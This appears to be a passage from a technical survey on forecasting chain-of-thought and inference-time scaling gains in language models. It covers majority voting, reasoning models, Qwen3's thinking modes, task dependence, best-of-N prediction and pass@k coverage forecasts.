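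Weighting votes by how confident the model seems doesn't help much either. Wang and colleagues weighted PaLM's votes by the probability the model assigned to each chain, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for a plain vote. Althoubi tried seven kinds of confidence weighting across eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote, mainly because the weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

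Even a perfect method of choosing among the samples can't find the right answer if none of them contains it. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports results from three models that each answered 150 questions 16 times. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was right 87.7% of the time, so better selection could add at most 9.3 percentage points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, none of the 16 responses was right.

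## Chain-of-thought gains in models trained to reason

In 2022, leaving the worked steps out of a prompt was usually enough to make a model answer directly. Developers have since trained on so many worked solutions that many models write out steps unprompted. Sprague and colleagues noted that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 already did this on reasoning problems in 2024. If a CoT prompt adds little to such a model, reasoning may no longer help, or the model may already reason without the prompt.

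Splitting the gain into two parts helps to tell these cases apart. Let *p*₀ be the score with direct answering and *p*₁ the score with a CoT prompt, as before, and let *p_d* be the score by default, when the prompt contains only the question. Then

$$p_1 - p_0 = (p_1 - p_d) + (p_d - p_0).$$

The curves fitted in 2024 forecast the whole gain, *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is the sum of two parts. Asking the model for steps adds *p*₁ − *p_d* to its default performance, and preventing it from writing any steps subtracts *p_d* − *p*₀. If CoT stops being useful as models improve, both parts should shrink. If developers have built CoT into the default behaviour, *p*₁ − *p_d* should shrink while *p_d* − *p*₀ stays large.

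A reasoning model and its predecessor usually both write out steps, so comparing them measures what longer chains and the training behind them add to ordinary CoT, rather than the gain from CoT itself.

### Asking for steps

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, tested eight models on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each of three conditions: telling the model to think step by step, telling it to answer without any explanation or thinking, and giving neither instruction. The table shows how many percentage points the step-by-step prompt added compared with the direct-answer prompt.

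| Model | Reasoning model | Average accuracy | Questions right in all 25 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | no | +13.5 | fell |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | no | +11.7 | +10.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | no | between +4.4 and +11.7 | −17.2 |
| GPT-4o | no | between +4.4 and +11.7 | no significant change |
| GPT-4o-mini | no | +4.4 (not significant) | fell |
| o4-mini | yes | +3.1 | no significant change |
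| o3-mini | yes | +2.9 | no significant change |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes | −3.3 | −13.1 |

For the five models without reasoning training, this is the whole gain, *p*₁ − *p*₀, and it was clearly positive for most of them. The default prompt gave a different picture. Meincke and colleagues found that many recent models reasoned in some form without a request, and that asking these models for steps had little effect. Most of their gain was therefore already in the default. (The default prompt also dropped the required answer format, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean.)

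The three reasoning models reason before they reply, so telling them to answer directly mainly shortens the reply. A gain of 3 points therefore measures what visible steps add to reasoning that has already taken place, not the value of the reasoning itself. Asking for visible steps made these models take 20% to 80% longer, or about 10 to 20 seconds per question, which a 3-point gain hardly justifies.

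The last column overstates the harm from CoT. With CoT, the number of questions Gemini 1.5 Pro answered correctly on every attempt fell by 34, or 17.2 points, although its average accuracy rose. A model that is right 99% of the time on a question has only a 78% chance of answering it correctly 25 times in a row (0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78). A vote over a few samples would remove most of these rare errors.

GSM8K results show the effect of the default more directly. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared a prompt containing only the problem with one that added "Let's think step by step". The phrase raised accuracy from 67.3% to 81.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 83.8% to 86.1% for Mathstral, a model specialised in maths, and from 88.6% to 90.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

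The ceiling explains only part of this difference, because in log-odds the gains were still 0.75 for Llama and about 0.2 for the other two. Llama also had more to gain because it sometimes started with its answer. On a problem about mixing drinks, it first wrote 16 litres, then correctly worked out 15, but went back to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got 15. The phrase helps most when the model would otherwise put its answer before its steps.

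Worked examples, the original form of CoT prompting, lowered accuracy when a model's default accuracy was high. Mathstral scored at most 74.2% with examples from the GSM8K training set, almost 10 points below its default, but Llama gained 13 points from them. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that examples force a model to copy an unfamiliar style and format, which interferes with solving the problem. They also warn that comparing a new method with this weakened baseline makes the method look better than it is.

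*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (Khan, 2025) seems to show the same decline across three OpenAI models. Khan reports that asking for step-by-step reasoning raised GSM8K scores from 86% to 91% for GPT-4o-mini, 88% to 93% for GPT-4o and 94.0% to 96.4% for GPT-5. A stricter prompt that forbade outside knowledge and common sense helped GPT-4o more than plain CoT did, but it did not raise GPT-5's score above its default. Khan concludes that stronger models need simpler prompts.

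The gain from plain CoT stayed about the same in log-odds, at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5. The share of errors it removed stayed between 36% and 42%, while the number of errors left to remove fell.

Neither pattern deserves much weight. Khan ran each problem once per prompt and tested the two GPT-4o models on only 100 problems, so a difference of 5 points could easily be chance. The GPT-5 result is harder to dismiss because it covers 1,317 problems, but it's unclear which model produced it. The paper lists the model as "gpt-5-preview-2024-10-01", a date ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The grading is also doubtful. One example marks 17 as a wrong continuation of 2, 3, 5, 8, 12, but the differences are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the next number should be 17.

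### When the request spoils the answer

Asking a model for steps can also change whether a program can read its answer. With one worked example in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% on GSM8K when Pushkin and colleagues searched its output for the dataset's answer marker. It scored 86.9% when they instead asked it to restate its final answer as a number.

Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, found that the same reasoning prompt produced large gains in some models and large losses in others. They gave 13 models written descriptions of household scenes in eight languages. On English questions about how a scene looks from another viewpoint, the prompt raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 10.2% to 42.7%. It added 23.8 points for Qwen3.5-Flash and 14.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, but lowered scores by 15.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.8 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.4 for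 GPT-4o.

Qwen2.5-7B may have had little real ability to lose. With the direct prompt in English, it scored 90% on one of the five viewpoint tasks, a yes-or-no check, but it scored between 0% and 3% on the same task in most other languages. This suggests that its English score came from a habit of answering that happened to be correct. If the reasoning prompt broke that habit, the loss on this task alone could lower the five-task average by up to 18 points.

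The hardest tasks required models to produce a map of the scene in JSON. Under the reasoning prompt, 11 of the 13 models produced valid JSON less often, and Mistral 7B's rate fell from 70.4% to 7.3%. Gemma-2-9B lost 21.6 points on these tasks and Qwen3.5-Flash lost 19.6. Pan and colleagues attribute the losses among open models to reasoning text that used up the limited space for the answer.

Broken formatting is a problem for software that has to read the output, but it isn't evidence that reasoning made the models worse at interpreting the scenes. A longer limit, or a separate request for the final JSON, might recover much of the loss. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether CoT gains shrink in stronger models. They do show that a forecast has to specify the prompt and the scoring rules as well as the model.

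### Taking the written steps away

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) tests what models can do without writing out their reasoning, using a task whose intermediate steps are known exactly. Four boxes hold the letters A to D, the prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model must give the final arrangement. The study covers 25 open models, some of them at several stages of training. With CoT, the model writes the contents of all four boxes after every swap. With direct answering, it can write only the final arrangement, which a random guess would get right 4.2% of the time.

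| Qwen3 model | CoT, 24 swaps | Direct, 4 or more swaps | Direct, 2 swaps | Follows an altered step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.7% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 18% |
| 1.7 billion | 44.7% | 5.0% | 23.3% | 85% |
| 4 billion | 85.0% | 4.8% | 46.3% | 91% |
| 8 billion | 69.3% | 5.1% | 44.7% | 94% |
| 14 billion | 99.7% | 3.9% | 58.3% | 99.6% |

The largest model gained 96 points from writing its steps on the 24-swap problems. Direct answering stayed at the level of guessing at every size, so it did not reduce the gain as the models improved. On the two-swap problems, direct answering improved, and the largest model gained only about 42 points from writing its steps. That gain should keep shrinking if bigger models learn to do two swaps internally.

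The last column measures whether the model relies on the steps it writes. Xin replaced one step in a chain with a wrong but possible arrangement and let the model continue. A model that relies on its steps should carry the error through to its answer. In Qwen3, reliance rose from 16–18% in the smallest models to 97–100% in the largest, along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint near 1 billion parameters. Across all 25 models, reliance had a correlation of 0.99 with the accuracy of the written steps.

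Part of that correlation is unavoidable, because a model that can't follow swaps can't carry an altered arrangement forward either. But even on problems where the model's own steps had been correct up to the altered one, reliance rose with size, from 44% at 0.6 billion parameters to 99.6% at 14 billion.

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that larger models often depend less on their chains of thought. The two results are compatible if many of the earlier tasks were ones that large models could do without writing out their reasoning. How much a model depends on its chain matters for safety as well as forecasting, because reading the chain helps people monitor the model only if the answer depends on it.

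This is good evidence that better models can need written steps as much as weaker ones do, at least on a task with many dependent steps. The evidence comes from one artificial task and models of up to 14 billion parameters, with Qwen3's thinking mode switched off. The curve also levels off because reliance can't exceed 100%, so the study can't show whether reliance would fall in much larger models.

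### Thinking switched on and off

Alibaba's open Qwen3 models run in thinking mode by default, writing a block of reasoning before each reply. A flag switches this off and leaves the block empty. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives scores in both modes for eight models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. The table shows the change in score when thinking is turned on, with the gain in log-odds in brackets. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU.

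| Parameters | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | MMLU-Redux |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 3.4% → 10.7% (1.2) | 55.2% → 77.6% (1.0) | 44.6% → 55.6% (0.4) |
| 1.7 billion | 13.4% → 48.3% (1.8) | 73.0% → 93.4% (1.7) | 64.4% → 73.9% (0.4) |
| 4 billion | 25.0% → 73.8% (2.1) | 84.8% → 97.0% (1.8) | 77.3% → 83.7% (0.4) |
| 8 billion | 29.1% → 76.0% (2.0) | 87.4% → 97.4% (1.7) | 79.5% → 87.5% (0.6) |
| 14 billion | 31.7% → 79.3% (2.1) | 90.0% → 96.8% (1.2) | 82.0% → 88.6% (0.5) |
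| 30 billion | 32.8% → 80.4% (2.1) | 89.8% → 98.0% (1.7) | 84.1% → 89.5% (0.5) |
| 32 billion | 31.0% → 81.4% (2.3) | 88.6% → 97.2% (1.5) | 85.7% → 90.9% (0.5) |
| 235 billion | 40.1% → 85.7% (2.2) | 91.2% → 98.0% (1.6) | 89.2% → 92.7% (0.4) |

As models get larger, the gain from thinking falls from 22 percentage points to 7 on MATH-500 and rises from 7 to around 50 on AIME. In log-odds, neither trend continues beyond 4 billion parameters. The gain stays near 2 on AIME, between 1.2 and 1.8 on MATH-500, and around 0.5 on MMLU-Redux. A forecaster who used MATH-500 scores in percentage points would have concluded that thinking would soon stop helping.

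The flat trend covers a narrower range of training compute than the parameter counts suggest. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only 3 billion parameters at a time, and the largest model uses only 22 billion, so the largest took about five or six times as much training compute as the 4-billion-parameter model if both were trained on the same text. The smaller models were also trained on the outputs of the two strongest ones, so the eight models aren't independent tests of the trend. And MATH-500 scores are close to the ceiling, with only six questions separating 96.8% from 98.0%.

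A bigger problem with treating these figures as CoT gains is that switching off Qwen3's thinking mode doesn't stop the model from writing steps in its reply. AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999, so the 32-billion-parameter model could hardly have got 31% of them right without any working. The table therefore compares long reasoning with short reasoning, and the gap between long reasoning and none is probably larger.

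How much a model writes with thinking "off" also depends on its developer. In July 2025, Qwen's developers replaced the two-mode models with separate Instruct and Thinking versions. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Instruct version, which has no thinking mode, on AIME 2024. It averaged 9,932 tokens per answer and scored 63.3%. Adding the old flag to the prompt barely shortened its answers. The original 4-billion-parameter model scored 25.0% with thinking off and 73.8% with it on. Using the new Instruct version as the baseline would reduce the apparent gain from thinking mode from about 49 points to about 10, because that version does its reasoning in the reply.

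Better training of the Instruct versions may also have helped. On business tasks in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), the original 235-billion-parameter model with thinking off barely beat a 14-billion-parameter model from the previous generation, while its Instruct successor ranked first. Some of the original gap between modes may therefore be due to poor training of the non-thinking mode.

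The evidence is thinner for the strongest models. *AstroAlertBench* (2026) tested models on classifying astronomical images into five types, with 1,500 examples per run. Switching on reasoning raised accuracy by 7 to 12 points for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-397B, far more than chance would explain. The paper also claims that the gain grows steadily with model capacity, but it tested only five model families, some of unpublished size, which isn't enough to establish that. The results do show that reasoning still helped leading models in spring 2026 on a task very different from school mathematics.

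### Reasoning models and their predecessors

In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of reasoning models over their predecessors. It fitted an S-shaped curve of score against training compute to each developer's models separately, then read the equivalent compute off that curve.

This gave OpenAI's o1 a CEG of about 9 over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. Estimates for other model pairs from OpenAI and Anthropic, including results on two mathematics tests, ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning models probably took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. GPT-4o also tended to write steps by default, so this gain is largely in addition to the gain from ordinary CoT.

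Epoch AI used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to separate better training from longer thinking, because the same model runs with or without extended thinking. The total gain is a product of two factors,

$$k_{\text{total}} = k_{\text{training}} \times k_{\text{thinking}},$$

and the two contributed roughly equally. If the total is 10, each factor is about 3.2.

The training factor in this split includes some longer reasoning, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking. Extended thinking increased its output by a further factor of 10 to 20. A different token limit would change both the total and the split.

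Epoch AI doubts several parts of its own method. The curves rest on few models, test questions may have leaked into training data, and the model pairs are partly guesswork. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and the Claude estimate assumes that 3.7 Sonnet is 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training. The curves also include other training improvements, which make compute look more productive than it was and could lead to an underestimate. A central value of 10 with a range of 1 to 100 seems about as precise as the data allow.

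Training matched models avoids the guesswork about pairs. In *Scale or Reason?* (2025), models of several sizes learned from the same data, either with written reasoning or with ordinary answers. On open-ended maths problems, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model beat the 14-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary answers. If both had seen the same amount of text in their initial training, the method Davidson and colleagues used for PaLM implies a CEG of at least 4.7 for the smaller model. That is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate, though it again comes from mathematics.

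Whether CoT has become part of a model's default behavior depends partly on what the training changes. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes an experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from larger models' outputs. Reinforcement learning raised its average score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6%, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0%. So the training made the model more likely to solve problems it could already solve sometimes.

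*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) makes a related argument from the inner workings of models: base models already have many of the mechanisms of reasoning, and further training teaches them when to use each one. It adds that what a model gains depends on the training method. Learning from a stronger model can also add new abilities. In the Qwen3 experiment, it raised the average score to 74.4% and the share of problems solved at least once to 93.3%, with about a tenth of the computing time.

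### Gone or built in

CoT prompts could have small effects on reasoning models because reasoning has become useless or because it has become automatic, since *p*₁ − *p_d* should shrink in either case. Only results from models that can't reason, or can reason less, can distinguish the two explanations. On the swap task, the largest Qwen3 model lost almost its whole score without the written steps. Switching off thinking lowered Qwen3 models' log-odds about as much at 235 billion parameters as at 4 billion, and it lowered leading models' scores on astronomical images by 7 to 12 points. This evidence strongly favours the view that the gains from reasoning are now part of the models' default performance.

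Gains from chain-of-thought (CoT) disappear on a fixed test once a model can solve it without writing out steps. Two-swap problems are nearing that point, and some grade-school word problems may follow. People who report that CoT no longer matters have often tested a strong model on easy questions, or asked it for steps it was already writing unprompted.

The difference *p*₁ − *p_d* is now easy to predict but not very interesting, because it will usually be close to zero for a model that reasons by default. The full gain is still worth forecasting, but *p*₀ is harder to measure than it was for base models. The 4-billion-parameter Instruct version of Qwen3 wrote thousands of tokens even with a flag set to turn thinking off. Anyone extending the 2024 curves to such models would have to force an immediate answer and check that the model gave one. Sprague and colleagues checked this by recording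 where in each output the answer appeared.

### The kind of task

How much chain-of-thought helps can depend more on the task than on the model. Sprague and colleagues found gains mainly in mathematics and symbolic problems, and ran a further experiment to find out why. They had models turn each problem into a formal plan, such as a short Python program. The model then either answered immediately or worked through the plan step by step, or an external program ran the plan.

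Having a plan accounted for little of the gain on many of the tests. Working through the plan step by step did much better, and the external program usually did better still. CoT therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model keep track of intermediate results, which the swap task also requires. Needing several facts isn't enough for a question to benefit from CoT, which brought no overall improvement on MuSiQue, where each question requires combining information from several passages.

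Outside mathematics and symbolic reasoning, Sprague and colleagues found significant gains in 59 of 182 combinations of model and dataset. Of these, 26 were on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, both of which include maths questions.

Reasoning models seem to have widened the range of tasks that chain-of-thought helps with. Epoch AI compared them with their predecessors on every benchmark where it had matching pairs, and found essentially no improvement on only about 10%. Scores on most of the rest rose by more than 5 points. The exceptions included GeoBench, which involves guessing where someone took a photograph, and a test of creative writing. But benchmark designers prefer questions whose answers are easy to check, and developers can train on such questions most easily, so the share of everyday uses that don't benefit could be well above 10%.

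Chain-of-thought helps least with recalling facts, because written steps can't supply knowledge that a model doesn't have. In a review of earlier work, *Post-Reasoning* (2026) describes a benchmark with 72 domains in which thinking brings little or nothing, mostly simple factual and general-knowledge questions. On common-sense questions in *StyleBench* (2025), large models scored about the same with every style of reasoning. Even their worst style gave them over 30%, while the best result for medium-sized models was just above 6%.

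Results on social and everyday reasoning are mixed, and the choice of test can reverse them. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same series on questions about what other people believe or intend. The reasoning models did clearly better on one benchmark, but lost every comparison on another and most on a third. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) reports nearly perfect scores where everyday inference agrees with textbook logic, and much lower scores where people ordinarily draw a different conclusion. Training on problems with provable answers could produce this pattern.

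Even formal tasks don't always benefit from thinking. In *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?* (2025), Qwen3 models translated sentences into logical formulas equally well with thinking on or off. When the models ranked candidate formulas, thinking made almost no difference for the 8-billion-parameter model but added up to 6 points for the 30-billion-parameter one. Translation may involve few intermediate results to keep track of, which would explain why thinking didn't help there.

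When accuracy is already near the ceiling, a small gain can remove a large share of the remaining errors. In *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026), thinking raised Qwen3-32B's exact matches from 96.1% to 97.6%. The paper calls this effect modest, but it removed 38% of the errors, about the same share as CoT removed in Khan's GSM8K results. Thinking can also hurt performance on very easy tasks. In *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, thinking made Qwen3.6-27B worse at recognising palindromes and left Gemma4-31B's scores essentially unchanged.

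Some losses are larger. Thinking lowered the scores of all six Qwen3 models tested on RULER, which measures how well models handle long texts, by 2 to 5 points. When Qwen3-32B had to write a creative piece of a given length, it scored 87.3% with thinking off and 73.5% with it on, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*. Turning thinking on raised the same model's AIME 2024 score by 50 points, so the average effect of thinking across tasks would be a poor forecast for any one of them.

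## Predicting the gain from a model's own sampled answers

The gain from voting depends on how a model's answers to each question are spread, which anyone who can run the model can measure directly. *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics* (Zhang and Li, 2026) uses this spread to forecast the gain from best-of-N, a method that samples N answers and returns the one ranked highest by a separate scoring model (a reward model). Unlike voting, which returns the most common answer, best-of-N can return an answer that came up only once.

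### Measuring the spread

Suppose a model answers the apple problem four times and gets 9, 9, 9 and 3. The agreement rate is the share of pairs of samples that match. Four samples make six pairs, of which three match, so the rate is 1/2. Answer entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a ,$$

where *p_a* is the share of samples that give answer *a*. Here it is −(0.75 ln 0.75 + 0.25 ln 0.25), or about 0.56. It would be 0 if all four answers matched and 1.39 if they were all different.

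The majority fraction, 3/4 here, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Zhang and Li use its standard deviation across questions, which is large when a model is consistent on some questions and scattered on others. They also record the position of the first correct sample and take the median over all questions that the model solved at least once. Of these statistics, only this median requires knowing the right answers. It is coarse, because it equals 1 for any model that gets more than half the questions right on its first try.

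### Ranking 56 configurations

The main predictor combines the spread of majority fractions, the median answer entropy, the position of the first correct sample and the variation in response length. Zhang and Li fitted it by ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, with sampling temperature as an extra input.

They tested it on 56 configurations, each pairing one fine-tuned model with one type of task (40 in maths and 16 in programming). The models had 2 to 9 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each was a developer's version trained further with one of six methods: supervised fine-tuning, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, or one of four methods that learn from preferences between responses. Each model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 questions at three temperatures. The maths questions came from GSM8K and the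 programming ones from HumanEval and a similar benchmark, MBPP.

For each test, Zhang and Li held out all configurations that shared a particular starting model and task type, fitted the predictor to the rest, and forecast the gains of the held-out group. They compared the forecast and measured gains by rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The correlation was 0.90, with a 95% interval of ±0.13. The next table compares predictors on the 50 configurations with complete data.

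| Predictor | Rank correlation with best-of-N gain |
|---|---|
| Four statistics combined | 0.89 |
| Average answer entropy | 0.89 |
| Agreement rate | 0.57 |
| Average reward-model score | 0.57 |
| Single-sample accuracy | −0.24 |

Average answer entropy, which can be computed without the correct answers, did as well alone as the four statistics together. This makes the result more believable, because a single simple statistic leaves less room for overfitting than four chosen from 18 candidates.

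Entropy did much better than the agreement rate, which is odd because both measure how concentrated the answers are. One possible reason is that entropy is more sensitive to rare answers. Suppose 60 of 64 samples agree. The entropy is 0.23 if the other four match each other and 0.32 if they are all different, but the agreement rate is about 0.88 either way. Rare answers matter to best-of-N because a good reward model can pick them out.

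*BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) provides some independent support from tasks about disagreement between human annotators. The best result any selection method could have achieved improved as the model's predictions became more diverse. However, this comparison was between questions, whereas Zhang and Li compared models.

Some of the 0.90 could have come from temperature, since a higher temperature makes the answers more varied and usually lowers the single-sample score that the gain is measured from. But an earlier version of the predictor, with 18 statistics and 32 configurations, had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 within each temperature. The four-statistic version also predicted the gains well when Zhang and Li left out one training method at a time (0.78 to 0.94), measured the gains with a different reward model (0.85), or moved from GSM8K to MATH-500 (0.79).

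A good ranking is enough for choosing which models to test further. The five configurations that the 18-statistic version ranked highest gained 18 points on average, compared with 9 for five chosen at random. This version is less useful for forecasting the size of a gain, because its largest error was 11 points, more than the average gain.

The saving in GPU time is also limited. Generating the answers took 6 to 12 minutes of GPU time per configuration, and scoring them with the reward model took about 30. The predictor avoids only the scoring, and someone first has to score about 19 configurations to fit it. Zhang and Li also did not test whether entropy ranks the gains better than a simple upper limit on best-of-N, the number of questions that the model solved at least once. Counting these questions requires the right answers.

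### Why it fails for votes

Zhang and Li used the 18-statistic version to forecast the gain from majority voting and got a rank correlation of 0.00 ± 0.46. The same version reached 0.87 for best-of-N on the same 32 configurations.

When a model's sampled answers are scattered, best-of-N can usually help, as long as some of the answers are right and the reward model is good, but voting can help or hurt. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. If the more common answer is right, unlimited votes raise accuracy on that question from 60% to 100%. If the less common answer is right, they lower it from 40% to zero. The entropy, agreement rate and majority fraction are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether voting will gain or lose 40 points. Best-of-N with a perfect reward model would gain 40 points in the first case and 60 in the second.

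The gain from voting depends on how often a wrong answer is the most common one. The median position of the first correct sample over 200 questions doesn't show this, although the position contains information about which answers are right.

The interval is wide enough to include a moderate correlation in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that these statistics are useless for voting. Nobody needs them for the questions Zhang and Li used, because anyone who has 64 samples per question and the right answers can count the votes and measure the gain.

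### Why it fails for programs

The other, worse failure occurred when Zhang and Li held out all programming tasks. The 18-statistic version's ranking of the programming configurations had a correlation of −0.56 ± 0.33 with the true order, so it was closer to the reverse of that order.

Computing the statistics requires a rule for deciding when two answers are the same. For maths problems, one can compare the final numbers. For programs, Zhang and Li compared the function's name and its list of arguments. Under this rule, two functions called `total(a, b)` count as the same answer even if one adds its inputs and the other subtracts them. Two correct programs count as different if one names its inputs `a` and `b` and the other names them `x` and `y`. The entropy of these answers is therefore a poor measure of the differences in behaviour that give a reward model something to choose between.

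This explains why a relation learned from maths wouldn't carry over, but not why the order was partly reversed. Perhaps models that often change the requested name or arguments also make other mistakes that selection can't repair, but nobody has tested this.

Including programming tasks in the fit helped only somewhat. The four-statistic version, fitted to the programming configurations, reached 0.35 on new HumanEval samples, even though the original fit had used the same questions. The 0.90 for maths and programming together therefore overstates how well the method ranks models on programming alone. Running the programs on the same inputs and comparing their outputs would be a better approach, so the problem may be the measurement rather than the idea.

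### What single-sample accuracy can't tell

Single-sample accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.24 ± 0.36 with the best-of-N gain. The interval includes zero, so accuracy did not reliably predict the gain in either direction. This seems at first to conflict with Ruan and colleagues' forecasts based on general capability.

Part of the explanation is that gains in accuracy points rise and then fall as models get stronger. Zhang and Li's regression fits a straight line to the gains, and such a line can be flat when the models lie on both sides of the peak, even if accuracy determines the gain exactly.

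The range of models also matters. The largest model in their comparison had less than five times as many parameters as the smallest, and much of the variation came from fine-tuning the same few models in six ways. Ruan and colleagues' base models spanned several orders of magnitude of training compute. A strong trend over that range can disappear among models of similar ability.

The two studies also measured different techniques, so the −0.24 doesn't refute the capability trend. But it is a good reason to choose between two similar models by sampling from both rather than by relying on the trend.

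### Finding a right answer and choosing it

The gain from best-of-N depends on whether any sample is right and on whether the reward model chooses it. Let pass@*k* be the share of questions for which at least one of *k* samples is right, and BoN@*k* the accuracy after selection. Then

$$\text{BoN@}k - \text{pass@}1 = (\text{pass@}k - \text{pass@}1) - (\text{pass@}k - \text{BoN@}k).$$

The first bracket is the potential gain from sampling, and the second is the part of that gain lost to imperfect selection. *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (Brown, 2025) calls the sampling problem coverage and the selection problem precision.

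Coverage can grow more than 200-fold. With 10,000 samples per problem, Brown raised the coverage of Gemma-2B, a small Google model, from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Pythia-160M, a model with only 160 million parameters, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

If a program can check each answer, as with formal proofs, the final score equals coverage. Otherwise, sampling a right answer may barely raise the score. Suppose one sample in 10,000 is right, and a scoring model accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It then accepts about 100 wrong answers for each right one. Voting doesn't help either, because an answer this rare almost never wins.

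Brown studied selection on real software bugs, where the model couldn't see the tests that decided whether its fix worked. When the model used its own tests and judgement to choose among 10 candidate fixes, it recovered about half of the gap between single-attempt accuracy and coverage.

Coverage is even less informative on multiple-choice tests. Someone guessing at random among four options has a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 tries.

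### Thousands of samples from a few

Coverage is easier to forecast than selection because it depends only on the probability *p_q* that one sample solves question *q*:

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_q \left[1-(1-p_q)^k\right].$$

The hardest questions make the forecast difficult. A model with a 0.1% chance per try of solving a question has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 tries, while a 0.01% chance per try gives only 10%. After 20 tries, both questions will almost certainly look impossible, and treating them as impossible makes the forecast too low.

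A forecaster therefore has to assume something about how the difficult questions are distributed. Brown fitted

$$\text{pass@}k \approx \exp(a k^{b})$$

to the coverage at up to 100 tries, estimated from 1,000 samples per problem, and forecast the coverage at 10,000. The average error was 2.5%, leaving out one set of formal proofs. A mixture of a few fixed difficulty levels had an average error of 22.6%. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the fitted values of *a* = −1.33 and *b* = −0.43 give 26% with one sample, 83% with 100 and 97% with 10,000.

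*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2025) derives a similar curve from the distribution of question difficulty. If the chance of failure follows a beta distribution across questions, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, the share of solvable questions still unsolved after *k* tries falls as *k*^(−β) when *k* is large. On MATH, β was about 0.35 for the three models fitted, so halving that share takes about seven times as many tries. The derivation assumes that tries are independent and that right answers can be recognised perfectly.

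The choice of fitting method matters when samples are scarce. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) showed in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* that a common shortcut, fitting a straight line to the logarithms of coverage and *k*, can predict that a model will solve more than 100% of the problems. They instead fitted a beta distribution directly to the number of successes and tries on each problem. They also used more of their samples on the hardest problems, because a model is nearly certain to solve a problem within 1,000 tries whether it succeeds on a quarter of tries or three quarters.

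With 10,000 samples spread over 100 to 200 problems, this method predicted the true coverage on MATH and CodeContests more accurately than earlier methods. The true values came from 10,000 samples per problem, so Kazdan and colleagues couldn't check success rates much below one in 10,000. If the problems' real difficulties don't follow a beta distribution, the forecast can stay wrong no matter how many samples one takes.

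### Models that don't exist yet

All these methods need samples from the model in question. A developer can use them to avoid scoring or sampling more answers, but not to predict how much a future model will gain. That would require forecasting the statistics of its sampled answers from weaker models, much as Ruan and colleagues forecast scores. Researchers have begun to do this for coverage.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, used cheaper models in the Pythia family to forecast the coverage of the most expensive one on 128 GSM8K problems. They fitted

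$$-\ln(\text{pass@}k) = E_0(k) + C_0(k)\, C^{-\alpha(k)},$$

where *C* is training compute and the other quantities are constants for each *k*. For one or 100 tries, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within a factor of about 100 of the target's compute. For 10,000 tries, the factor was about 30.

Longer forecasts look much less reliable. *E*₀ is the part of the error that no amount of compute removes. For a single try it was about 2, which implies a maximum accuracy of e⁻², or 14%. When Schaeffer and colleagues replaced compute with parameter count and amount of training text, *E*₀ rose to 3.87, which implies a maximum of 2%. Both formulas fitted the Pythia models reasonably well, but their maximums differ by a factor of seven, and models from other families score far above either.

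*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) came closer to forecasting the whole distribution of success rates, by letting both its average and its spread depend on model size and training text. Using the average alone gives forecasts that are too high. If a model solves one question 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its coverage after five tries is 70%, but a forecast that assumes the 50% average for both questions gives 97%.

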